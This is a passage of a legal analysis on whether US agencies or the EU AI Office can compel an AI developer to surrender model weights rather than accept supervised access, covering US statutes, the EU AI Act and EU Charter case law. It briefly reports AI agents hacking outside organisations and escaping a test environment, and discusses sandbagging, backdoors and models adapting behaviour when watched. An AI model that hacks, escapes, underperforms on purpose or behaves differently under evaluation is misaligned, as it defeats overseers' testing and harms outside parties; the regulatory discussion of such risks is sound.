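Both cases are about excluding a company from procurement, not about access to its weights. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin stressed that the department could stop using Claude whenever it liked. An order to hand over weights takes something from an unwilling company, so a court might expect better reasons than it would for an exclusion. The cases are mainly useful for judging whether an agency can satisfy a requirement like this one with a bare assertion. Judge Lin held that it cannot. The D.C. Circuit did not hold otherwise, but it accepted a reason that many agencies could give.

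Suppose the law behind the example demand contained the same requirement. The office would probably lose before Judge Lin if its written finding stated only that lesser access was inadequate. It would have to discuss the developer's offer and explain which tests the offer's terms would prevent. The office might succeed before the D.C. Circuit panel by arguing that a copy avoids the delay and uncertainty of negotiating over each experiment at the developer's site. The developer would reply that the department faced many possible uses by many contractors, whereas the office had to assess a single offer.

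The department also complained that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Lin noted that the same was true of other AI models, and that nothing in the record explained why testing before deployment would be insufficient. An office that fears sandbagging would be making a similar complaint, and would need to explain why supervised access to this model's weights could not address the fear.

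Judge Lin's August order also describes an arrangement that could serve as a less intrusive form of custody. Claude already runs on Department of War systems, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter the model or shut it down there. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts. If the office wanted a copy of the weights mainly to keep its test questions secret, it would have to explain why a similar installation, limited to testing, would not be enough. It would have a good reason to want the copy if it needed to retrain the model on classified material and the installation did not allow that.

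### The Defense Production Act

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its best-known power lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. Commerce Department rules generally allow a company to reject such an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that never gives customers its weights could rely on that rule, but one that already installs custom weights in customers' data centres could not.

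An office that wanted to test a model would more naturally turn to the Act's information power, at 50 U.S.C. 4555, which lets the president obtain information, require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises and property. But the statute requires regulations ensuring that officials first define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and confirm that no adequate and authoritative data are available from a federal or other responsible agency.

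The condition about existing data is narrower than a necessity test, because it concerns what data other agencies already have, not whether officials could get the data less intrusively. The condition would help the developer if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested the same model, though the office could reply that results from API access were not adequate to rule out a dangerous ability. The duty to define a purpose may be more useful to the developer. If the office had defined its inquiry as a pre-release test, it could not easily justify keeping the copy for a later incident.

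It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act's information power covers weights. The office would say that weights are information in the ordinary sense. The developer would argue that the statute lets officials inspect property, which fits supervised access to weights much better than a transfer. Past practice also favours the developer. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their safety tests and how they protected their weights, but he did not ask for the weights themselves. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

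Another provision of the Act fits AI models poorly. It lets a company keep its original records on its own premises if it gives the government a certified copy. This helps a company that needs its paper ledgers to run its business, but it would not help a developer that wants to avoid handing over a copy of its weights.

The office would also have to show that the test falls within the Act's information power, which officials may use only to administer or enforce the Act or to study the country's industrial capacity for defence. Testing whether an unreleased model could help someone with biological weapons might not qualify.

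Finally, most of the Act is temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an office relying on the Act in late 2026 would have to identify a later extension. Hegseth's threat suggests that the department considered the Act available in February. Under its own text, the information power continues for two years after the Act lapses, but the general expiry clause does not list that power among its exceptions.

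### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions or reporting requirements to ten or more people or companies. The agency must certify to the White House's Office of Management and Budget that it needs the information for its work, that the request does not unnecessarily duplicate information it could reasonably get elsewhere, and that it has reduced the burden as far as practicable. If the agency skips this process, it generally cannot penalise anyone for failing to respond.

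The example demand is outside the Act because it goes to one developer. The Act also exempts investigations of specific companies. The Act could matter more if an agency ordered every leading developer to deposit its weights. There might be fewer than ten such developers, but the budget office's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry meets the Act's threshold of ten.

Even then, the agency could argue that weights are not "information" under those rules, which generally exclude samples of products. A developer that had relied on *Morton Salt* to resist a subpoena, comparing its weights to a car, would find it awkward to argue here that they are information.

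### The general duty to consider alternatives

Even without a special statute, an agency usually has to consider obvious alternatives. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the government dropped a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The government expected manufacturers to choose belts that people could easily detach, which might save few lives. The Court held that the decision was arbitrary because the government had not considered requiring airbags alone. It applied similar reasoning in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), where the government had ended a programme for immigrants brought to the country as children without considering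 whether to withdraw benefits such as work permits but keep the protection from deportation.

The duty to consider alternatives is limited. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Jones* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal demand that gun dealers in four states bordering Mexico report certain multiple rifle sales. Dealers argued that the government should have considered narrower ways of choosing who had to report. The court held that an agency has to consider only significant, viable and obvious alternatives, and the agency does not have to choose the mildest.

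The offer in the example is obvious because the developer made it directly to the office. A court would probably find the order arbitrary if the office rejected the offer without explanation. It would probably uphold the order if the office gave a reasonable explanation, such as the need to keep its questions about biological weapons secret, even if the judge would have preferred a supervised visit. The explanation must date from the time of the decision. Judge Lin counted the Department of War's changing justifications against it, and a developer could make the same argument against an office that thought of a reason only after the lawsuit began.

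The form of the demand also affects when and how a developer can challenge it. A court will usually not review an investigative subpoena under the Administrative Procedure Act before the agency tries to enforce it. At that stage, the court would apply the more lenient subpoena rules. A binding order with its own penalties is easier to challenge early. The Act does not cover the president, so the developer would have to challenge the agency that carried out a presidential order.

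A developer that wins on this ground may only delay the demand, because courts usually send the decision back to the agency, which can demand the weights again with better reasons. But the office in the example wants to test the model before release, so a delay of several weeks could defeat its purpose.

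## What level of access does the EU AI Act let the Commission demand?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine a company that refuses, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

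The Commission's rules for using its power explicitly mention weights, so the AI Office does not have to argue that a general power over information covers them, as an American agency probably would. It is less clear whether access to the weights includes taking a copy away.

### From documents to a fine

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91 of the Act, is to request the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to check their compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

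Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. The office may do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in which case the Act does not require it to request documents first. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one likely reason for such an investigation, but the words "in particular" before the reference to an alert allow for other reasons.

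Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, with insufficient documents or an alert from the panel leading to an evaluation. The office will probably follow that sequence in most cases, but a developer could not defeat a systemic-risk investigation just by showing that the office had skipped the document stage.

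The example demand involves tests for biological and cyber risks, so it fits the systemic-risk ground. The developer would gain little even if the office had to use the compliance ground. Under that ground, the office can evaluate the model once the documents prove insufficient, and Article 92 does not give API access priority over access to the weights.

The office may also, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access, to learn about the company's own tests and safeguards. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls informal compliance talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. EU courts sometimes make an institution explain why it departed from a practice it had announced, but the AI Office's statement is probably too vague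 to help a developer much.

A request for access must state reasons as well as a purpose, whereas a request for documents need only state a purpose. So if the office explained why it wanted to test the model but not why it wanted its own copy, the developer could argue that the request lacked reasons for demanding the copy.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Article 101 sets the same cap for every breach it covers, although Christoph gives a cap of 1% for refusing access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. It must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can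 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 92 does not let officials enter a building and take the weights, so a developer that refuses will still have them. It is also unclear whether the Commission could impose the kind of daily fine that made Lavabit's owner give up his encryption keys. The Act and the Commission's rules both mention periodic penalty payments, but neither specifies when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be.

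### What the Commission's rules add

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In July 2026 the Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which came into force on 10 August. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. The regulation's preamble gives proportionality as one reason for this requirement.

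Under the regulation, a decision may include API access, internal access, and access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. Officials may also get the means to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. The list is expressly open-ended, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

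Two phrases in the regulation might limit a demand for weights. First, the access requested must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". In EU law, "appropriate" is the usual word for the suitability step of proportionality. A demand for a copy of the weights would easily pass that step.

Second, developers must give access to all the elements of the model that are "necessary" to achieve an evaluation's objectives. This looks more like a necessity test, but it appears in a sentence about how promptly and fully developers must cooperate, so the Commission could read it as a guarantee that officials get everything they need. A developer would read it as a limit, since the sentence creates no duty to give access to elements that officials do not need. Even on that reading, the word determines which parts of the model officials may examine but does not clearly determine who keeps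 a copy of them.

### Does access to weights include a copy?

A developer would first argue that "access", in its ordinary sense, does not mean receiving a copy. An employee with access to the weights can run and study them on the company's machines, but the company would hardly expect the employee to take a copy home. Other parts of the regulation are consistent with this reading. A decision may set minimum standards for latency and throughput (how quickly the model responds and how much work it can handle), which make sense for a service that the developer hosts. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would track officials' use of the model, which would be unnecessary if the Commission ran a copy on its own systems.

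EU legislators have also expressly granted a power to copy elsewhere in the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, inserted Article 75a on inspections of AI systems, the products that companies build around models. During an inspection, AI Office officials may "take or obtain in any form copies of or extracts from" records and data. Article 92 contains no such wording, and the Commission added none in the implementing regulation it adopted 12 days later.

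The Commission could reasonably reply that the provisions on latency and logging show only that some access takes place on the developer's machines, which nobody disputes. Article 92 also obliges developers to "supply the information requested", and weights are arguably information. The Act's confidentiality rules require authorities to delete data they no longer need, so the legislators evidently expected authorities to hold some data.

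On balance, the wording fits supervised access to the weights better than a transfer of them, though no court has interpreted it. If a court read "access" in the Act more narrowly than the Commission did, the open-ended list in the implementing regulation would not help the Commission, because an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of a power, not enlarge it.

The AI Office might try to get a copy of the weights through Article 75a instead. Christoph notes that the amendment, then still a proposal, would put the office in charge of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. These would include many popular chatbots. Inspectors at such a company could argue that the weights are "data" they may copy. But they may enter only premises in the EU, and an American developer might keep its weights elsewhere. A court might also object if the office used its power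 over AI systems to avoid the limits on its power over models.

### How the draft changed

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft already listed weights and employee-level access, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported. It did not require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

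CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the trade association that supported Anthropic in the American litigation, called the draft's access powers unlimited and clearly disproportionate. It wanted API access to be the preferred method where documents were not enough, and the regulation to describe model access as a last resort. It also warned that switching off logs would conflict with the Act's requirement that developers protect their most capable models from attack.

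BSA (2026), which represents business software companies and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, went further and asked the Commission to remove weights from the list. It argued that this access "exceeds what is necessary for regulatory assessment" because officials could also retrain the model and put it to other uses. BSA pointed out that the voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, does not require them to give outside evaluators the weights and allows API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead. It also feared that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law would copy a European demand for weights.

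The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, took the other side. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported access to weights because API testing can miss some systemic risks. It cited METR's warning that its own test of OpenAI's o3 could not reliably detect sandbagging. It also welcomed the power to switch off logging, since a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

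BSA's best objections are to losing custody of the weights, while the evidence Uuk cites supports looking inside the model. Supervised access would largely address both concerns. BSA suggested "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". If these let officials work on the weights, they would come close to the second half of the offer in the example. BSA's claim that controlled API access could fully meet the office's needs is much weaker, given what METR found.

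The table shows how far the final text met the main requests.

| Request | Made by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove weights from the list | BSA | Refused |
| Prefer API access and treat model access as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Refused |
| Limit access to what is necessary and proportionate | BSA | Partly met: access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Require a dialogue before any request for access | BSA | Refused: the dialogue remains optional |
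| Let developers keep their logs running | CCIA Europe and BSA | Mostly refused: the Commission may have logging disabled where necessary, but the draft's words "and remove" are gone |
| Guarantee access to versions with and without safeguards | Uuk | Not stated, though the ban on obstructive constraints may achieve much of it |
| Set stricter rules on experts' independence | Uuk | Partly met: experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them |
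| Allow at least four weeks, not 14 days, to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | Partly met: at least 21 days |

The Commission's choice of the word "appropriate" could matter in court. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had proposed the phrase "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", according to PPC Land. The final text has a similar sentence but uses the weaker test of "appropriate". A government lawyer would argue that the Commission considered and rejected a necessity test. The developer could answer that the Commission cannot remove limits set by the Act or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

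The final text also retained the Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, on a preliminary finding that its developer has broken the Act, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This could put more pressure on a developer than a fine. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such interim measures only against AI systems, not models. If the power is valid, a developer that refused access to a model suspected of helping with biological weapons might have to delay the model's release while it disputed access to the weights.

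### Stricter limits elsewhere in the Act

The AI Act contains a last-resort rule, but it applies to source code. Under Article 74(13), national authorities may see the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements and they have either exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. Article 75a applies the same rule to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems.

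The AI Office may therefore have to try other methods before it reads a chatbot's source code, but Article 92 has no such rule for the underlying model's weights. The developer would call this absurd, since the weights are usually the more valuable secret. The Commission would reply that the legislators wrote a last-resort rule where they wanted one. A plausible reason for the difference is that many national authorities can ask for source code under Article 74, which makes a leak more likely, whereas only the Commission can use Article 92, and it may investigate much larger risks. A court would probably find the Commission's reading more convincing than the argument that Article 74's rule also applies to Article 92.

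Article 78(2) is more useful to the developer because it requires authorities to request "only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers under the Act. Authorities must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

Article 78(2) probably covers an evaluation under Article 92, though the Commission might argue that it does not, because the provision mentions AI systems and not models. Article 78 names the Commission among the bodies it binds and refers to all their powers under the Act. The implementing regulation also applies Article 78(2) to the outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models, and it would be odd if the rule bound those experts but not the Commission.

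A request for access to a model is less clearly a request for "data". When officials put questions to a model on the developer's servers, they are arguably using a service. It is much harder to deny that a file of weights is data, so the strict-necessity rule applies more naturally to a transfer of weights than to supervised access. The Commission would also find it awkward to argue that weights are "information" that developers must supply under Article 92 but are not "data" under Article 78.

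Under the Act, the Commission may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it, so a copy of the weights might not stay with the Commission. A decision demanding weights could rule out such exchanges, and a developer worried about the number of copies would have reason to ask for that condition.

### What the AI Office has done so far

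The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

The office has also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations during the summer, including Hugging Face. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

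No Article 92 decision demanding access to a model had become public by early December 2026. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said in the spring that the Commission would ensure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed" once the powers took effect. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under voluntary arrangements. OpenAI gave ENISA access within about a week of Astra's release. Anthropic took more than three months to do so after agreeing in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received or what kind of access it has.

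These arrangements could help either side in a dispute about weights. A developer could cite them as evidence that European officials can test the most capable models without an order. The office could answer that several months is too long to wait when a model may be dangerous, and that ENISA's tests concern only cybersecurity.

### The example demand under the Act

The developer would first object that its model is unreleased. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. If that exclusion covers the model in the example, the AI Office cannot demand any access to it under Article 92, even through an API.

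The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Office also notes that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty applies before a model is on sale, though that duty doesn't give the AI Office a power to test the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may force an answer, because one of the incidents began inside a test environment.

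The objection no longer applies once the developer releases the model in the EU. The AI Office could then open a systemic-risk investigation without first requesting documents, and the regulation would let it examine the weights. The AI Office would have a strong case if the developer offered only API access. But the developer in the example also offers supervised access to the weights, so it can argue that it has already agreed to the access the regulation specifies.

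The office would also have to explain why it needs custody, and EU law weakens two of the best reasons. The first is to keep classified test questions secret, but the office can order the developer to disable logging. That would not fully protect the questions, because the developer would still control the machines, but a court could ask why the office had not tried it. The second is to keep a copy in case of a later incident. Article 78(2) makes this harder because it requires the office to delete the data once it no longer needs them for the purpose for which it obtained them. The office could try to define that purpose broadly enough to include later incidents, but the demand would then be harder to present as strictly necessary.

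A transfer must also satisfy the Act's cybersecurity requirement. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 people, The Next Web reports, and might need outside experts to run the tests. The Commission must check those experts' security arrangements before it appoints them. If the experts worked on their own systems, the weights would be exposed in another place.

The AI Office would have its strongest case for demanding a copy of the weights if testing at the developer's site failed in practice. A developer that allowed only slow hardware, or forbade officials to retrain the model on dangerous material, would probably breach the rule against constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The office could first order the developer to lift those constraints. If the developer still obstructed the tests, the case for both a copy and a fine would be much stronger.

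Without such a failure, the Commission would struggle to fine the developer for refusing to hand over a copy of its weights. Article 101 allows fines for failing to make access available, and the developer would have made it available in a form that the regulation lists. The Commission would have to persuade the EU courts that "access" includes a copy and that lesser access would not be enough. The courts would also test the demand against the Charter.

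## How would the EU courts test a demand for weights under the Charter?

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the European Commission even when it acts within its powers. So even if a court decided that "access" in the AI Act includes taking a copy of the weights, the developer in the example could still argue that the demand breaches its Charter rights. It would sue in the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, and could then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The closest precedents come from competition law, where the Commission has demanded documents from companies for decades.

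### The rights a developer would plead

The most natural claim is under Article 16, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. That freedom includes choosing whom to deal with and on what terms, and an order to hand over the company's main product overrides that choice. But Article 16 is one of the weaker rights in the Charter. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice said public authorities may limit this freedom in a broad range of ways in the public interest.

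Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Weights are hard to classify as property under it, as they are under American law. A 2016 EU directive protects trade secrets against theft and misuse but gives their holders no exclusive right to the information. The developer could still argue that weights are property because companies license them for money. A court that agreed would ask whether the order deprives the developer of its property or only regulates its use. Article 17 allows deprivation only with fair compensation paid in good time, which the AI Act does not provide for. The office would answer that the developer has not lost its property because it keeps its own copy.

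Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications. EU courts apply it to companies too, though they allow officials more latitude in an office than in a home. In 2013 the General Court called an inspection of the railway company Deutsche Bahn a clear interference with this right. In *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020), the President thought the same reasoning could apply to a written demand for Facebook's documents. A developer can therefore rely on Article 7 even if no official enters its building, whereas American law is much stricter about officials entering a building than about orders to hand material over. Article 7 would help more if officials also demanded stored conversations with users, because weights are not messages between people.

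### From legal basis to suitability

Article 52(1) sets the same conditions for limiting any of these rights. A court first asks whether the limit has a basis in law and respects the essence of the right, then tests proportionality.

The developer's best argument about the legal basis comes from the second *Schrems* case (2020), on transfers of personal data to the United States. The Court of Justice held that the law permitting an interference must itself define how far the interference may go. Article 92 of the AI Act mentions source code but neither weights nor copies, and the Commission added weights in its own regulation. The office could cite *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), about filters for copyrighted material, in which the Court accepted that legislators may use open wording to keep up with changing circumstances. That argument is good for new testing methods but weaker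 for custody of the weights, because legislators in 2024 already knew that files could be copied.

Few measures fail because they destroy the essence of a right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice considered a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. It found that even this left the essence of privacy intact, because the directive did not let authorities read what people had written or said. The developer might argue that secrecy is the essence of a trade secret, but it would probably lose, because showing the weights to officials in confidence does not end their secrecy and the developer could go on selling access to its model.

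The office should easily pass the next two steps, legitimate aim and suitability. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime is an aim of general interest.

### When is an alternative good enough?

If several suitable measures are available, an EU institution must choose the least onerous. The comparison is demanding for a company that proposes an alternative, as *Sky Österreich* shows. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving access to its signal, which was practically nothing. A milder rule would have let Sky recover part of what it had paid for the rights. The Court of Justice upheld the law because higher charges might have stopped some broadcasters from showing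 the extracts, so the milder rule would have served the public's access to information less effectively.

The developer's offer therefore has to be as effective as a copy of the weights. It lets the office see as much, but the office would say that an effective test also needs secrecy, freedom to change plans and the chance to repeat an experiment later. The developer could reply that the office should ask for these things as conditions of the visit. On that view, the court should compare the copy with the best supervised access the office could obtain, not just with the first offer.

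That reply is persuasive for everything except the most sensitive test questions. If developer staff maintain the machines, the office can never be sure that they have not seen a classified prompt. A court that accepted this concern would find the offer less effective than a copy, even if a leak was unlikely. It would still have to ask whether a sealed copy in a government facility would protect the questions just as well, since that too is less onerous than a copy that officials may use freely.

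Judges examine such questions more closely in some cases than in others. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of veterinary drugs challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. The Court of Justice said it would overturn this kind of policy choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, by contrast, the Court reviewed the directive strictly because the interference with privacy was so serious, and struck it down. The directive covered people with no link to any crime, put no objective limits on officials' access to the records and did not protect the records well enough against abuse.

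The Court was strict because stored communications reveal a great deal about people's private lives. The developer would like the same strict approach and shares the concern about abuse, but an order for a company's product is closer to *Sky Österreich*, so the judges would probably leave the office some room for judgement. They might leave it less than they leave legislators, who make political choices for a whole industry, because the office is making a decision about one company and can explain its reasons in detail.

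### Stating the purpose and keeping to it

A court can judge whether a demand is necessary only if it knows what the demand is for. In 2011 the Commission issued a decision requiring the German cement maker HeidelbergCement to answer a very long questionnaire about suspected collusion between cement companies. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled that decision because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for anyone to tell which answers it needed. The Commission had already been investigating for more than two years when it sent the questionnaire, so it could have been more precise.

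An order for weights "to assess systemic risks" might also be too vague. The order in the example is better because it names biological weapons and cyberattacks. The courts expect less detail at the start of an investigation than later, so the office can be less precise if it demands the weights on the first day, but it will not have tried anything milder. If it first accepts 30 days of API access, it will have to explain what those tests left unanswered.

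The stated purpose also limits what officials may look for. In 2011 the Commission sent inspectors to Deutsche Bahn to look for evidence about the price of electricity for trains. It had also told them about a separate complaint against a subsidiary that runs freight terminals, and they found documents about that complaint too. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two later inspections that those documents had prompted. But it rejected the company's argument that inspectors need a judge's permission in advance, because the EU courts can review an inspection afterwards.

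Officials testing a model for biological risks therefore could not also search it for pirated books. The developer could watch for such a search if the testing took place at its own site, but would have to rely on the office's records if the office had its own copy.

*Nexans v Commission* (2020) would help the office more. Inspectors looking for evidence of a power cable cartel copied data from company computers and finished examining it in Brussels. The Court of Justice allowed this where it makes an inspection more effective or spares the company a long disruption. That reasoning is close to the office's argument that copying a file is less trouble than hosting a team of scientists. However, competition law expressly lets inspectors take copies, whereas Article 92 does not. Nexans' lawyers could also attend the examination in Brussels, and the Commission had to delete whatever it did not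 need as evidence. If the office had to treat a copy of the weights in the same way, it would have to delete the whole file soon after the tests.

### Meta's 729,417 documents

The fullest recent ruling on Commission demands for information arose from an investigation of Facebook, now Meta. In 2018 a committee of the UK Parliament published internal Facebook emails about the terms on which it shared data with other businesses. The Commission suspected that Facebook had kept data from its rivals. In March 2019 the Commission sent Facebook more than 100 questions, and Facebook's lawyers chose which documents to send in reply. According to Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*, they sent only a handful, and the Commission had expected many more.

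In November 2019 the Commission ordered Meta to search the files of 58 people for certain words and phrases. After complaints and negotiations, it replaced this in May 2020 with an order covering three people and fewer search terms. Meta risked a penalty of €8 million a day if it did not comply. Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025) reported that Meta later complained of thousands of search terms, but a Commission lawyer put the number in the hundreds. Some were everyday phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "not good for us", which the Commission had found in company emails about sharing data.

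The search produced 729,417 documents. Meta sued in July 2020 and agreed in August to hand over 645,459 of the documents. It asked the President of the General Court to suspend the order for the other 83,958, about 12% of the total. These included family messages, letters to doctors and papers about the company's taxes.

In October 2020, the President granted only part of this request. He suspended the order for documents that were unrelated to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data, until the Commission set up a virtual data room for them. Meta had to send these documents to the Commission separately. As few investigators as possible could then read them in the data room, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could comment before the investigators added any document to the case file. The Commission had proposed a similar procedure in May.

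In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court dismissed Meta's whole case. Competition law lets the Commission demand "all necessary information". The judges interpreted this generously, requiring only that the Commission reasonably suppose, when it makes the demand, that the information may help it find out whether a company broke the law. The search terms in the Commission's order would inevitably also catch irrelevant documents. The judges examined only the terms that Meta had challenged individually at the start, and refused to assess whether the order as a whole was necessary. Alessi calls this approach relatively lenient.

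The judges then applied Article 52(1) to Meta's claim under Article 7, and here they did consider whether a less onerous measure would have worked. The table lists the alternatives before them and the nearest equivalents in a dispute about weights.

| Alternative | The General Court's answer | Nearest equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's lawyers decide which documents are relevant | Rejected: they might leave out useful documents, and the Commission could not check | The developer runs the tests and reports the results |
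| Meta describes the sensitive documents but keeps them | Rejected: the data room already protected privacy well enough | The developer describes the model's abilities in writing |
| Meta asks the people concerned for consent | Rejected: data protection law did not require it | None |
| Investigators read the sensitive documents in a data room, with Meta's lawyers present | Accepted | A sealed copy in a government facility, with the developer's staff present |

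Meta's proposals were much weaker than the developer's offer. Meta wanted to filter the evidence before investigators saw it, so they would never have known what they had missed. In the example, officials would examine the weights directly. The Court's objection has some force against the first half of the offer, because a developer that hosts an API could alter the answers, but little against the second half, as long as officials control the machine while they work.

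Relying on the data room may be risky for the developer, however. Meta had also asked for a room that its own lawyers would maintain, but the President made it send the documents to the Commission. A judge seeking a similar compromise over weights might give the Commission a copy and restrict what officials may do with it, which would protect the developer from misuse but not from theft.

The Meta ruling's broad reading of "necessary information" would not help the developer either. Meta mainly complained that the Commission had asked for irrelevant material, whereas weights are obviously relevant to what a model can do. The developer would have to rely on the separate rule that the Commission must choose the least onerous measure. It would also need to put every objection in its first written submission, because the judges refused to consider challenges to search terms that Meta first raised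 in its reply.

Meta appealed. In a parallel case about Facebook Marketplace, it argued that the General Court should have assessed the necessity of the demand as a whole, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) records. In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss both appeals. He thought that numbers alone could not determine whether a demand was necessary, and that the Commission had some discretion over how to investigate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). An office that preferred a copy of the weights to a visit would cite the point about discretion. The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judgment determines how much either side can rely on the 2023 ruling.

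### Showing a trade secret to an authority

The office could also cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scores. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet replied that this was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the customer's data. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the customer could see.

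Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not use trade secrecy to keep the information from the authority, and the developer in the example could not expect to do so either. But the authority needed to see the information only to settle a dispute, not to run the scoring system on its own computers for other purposes. The case supports showing the weights to officials, which the developer has already offered to do.

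### Weighing the benefit against the harm

Even if only a copy would do, the office could still lose at the last step, balancing, where the size of any shortfall in the developer's offer matters. Suppose supervised access would answer every question except a few classified ones. That offer would not defeat the demand on necessity, because it is less effective than a copy. But the judges can then ask whether answering those few questions justifies giving the office unlimited custody of the model.

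The office would argue that even one of those questions might concern a weapon that could kill thousands of people, while the developer's interest is commercial. That argument is strong, but the risk of theft weakens it. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, theft of the government's copy would endanger the public as well as the developer's profits. The office would need to show that its security is good enough for the copy to prevent more danger than it creates.

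The developer would need evidence of poor security, not just a general fear of leaks. In the Meta case, the General Court of the European Union refused to assume that European Commission officials would break their duty of professional secrecy. Outside experts who test models for the Commission owe the same duty under its July regulation. But that duty does not protect weights from hackers, so a court might treat evidence about computer security differently.

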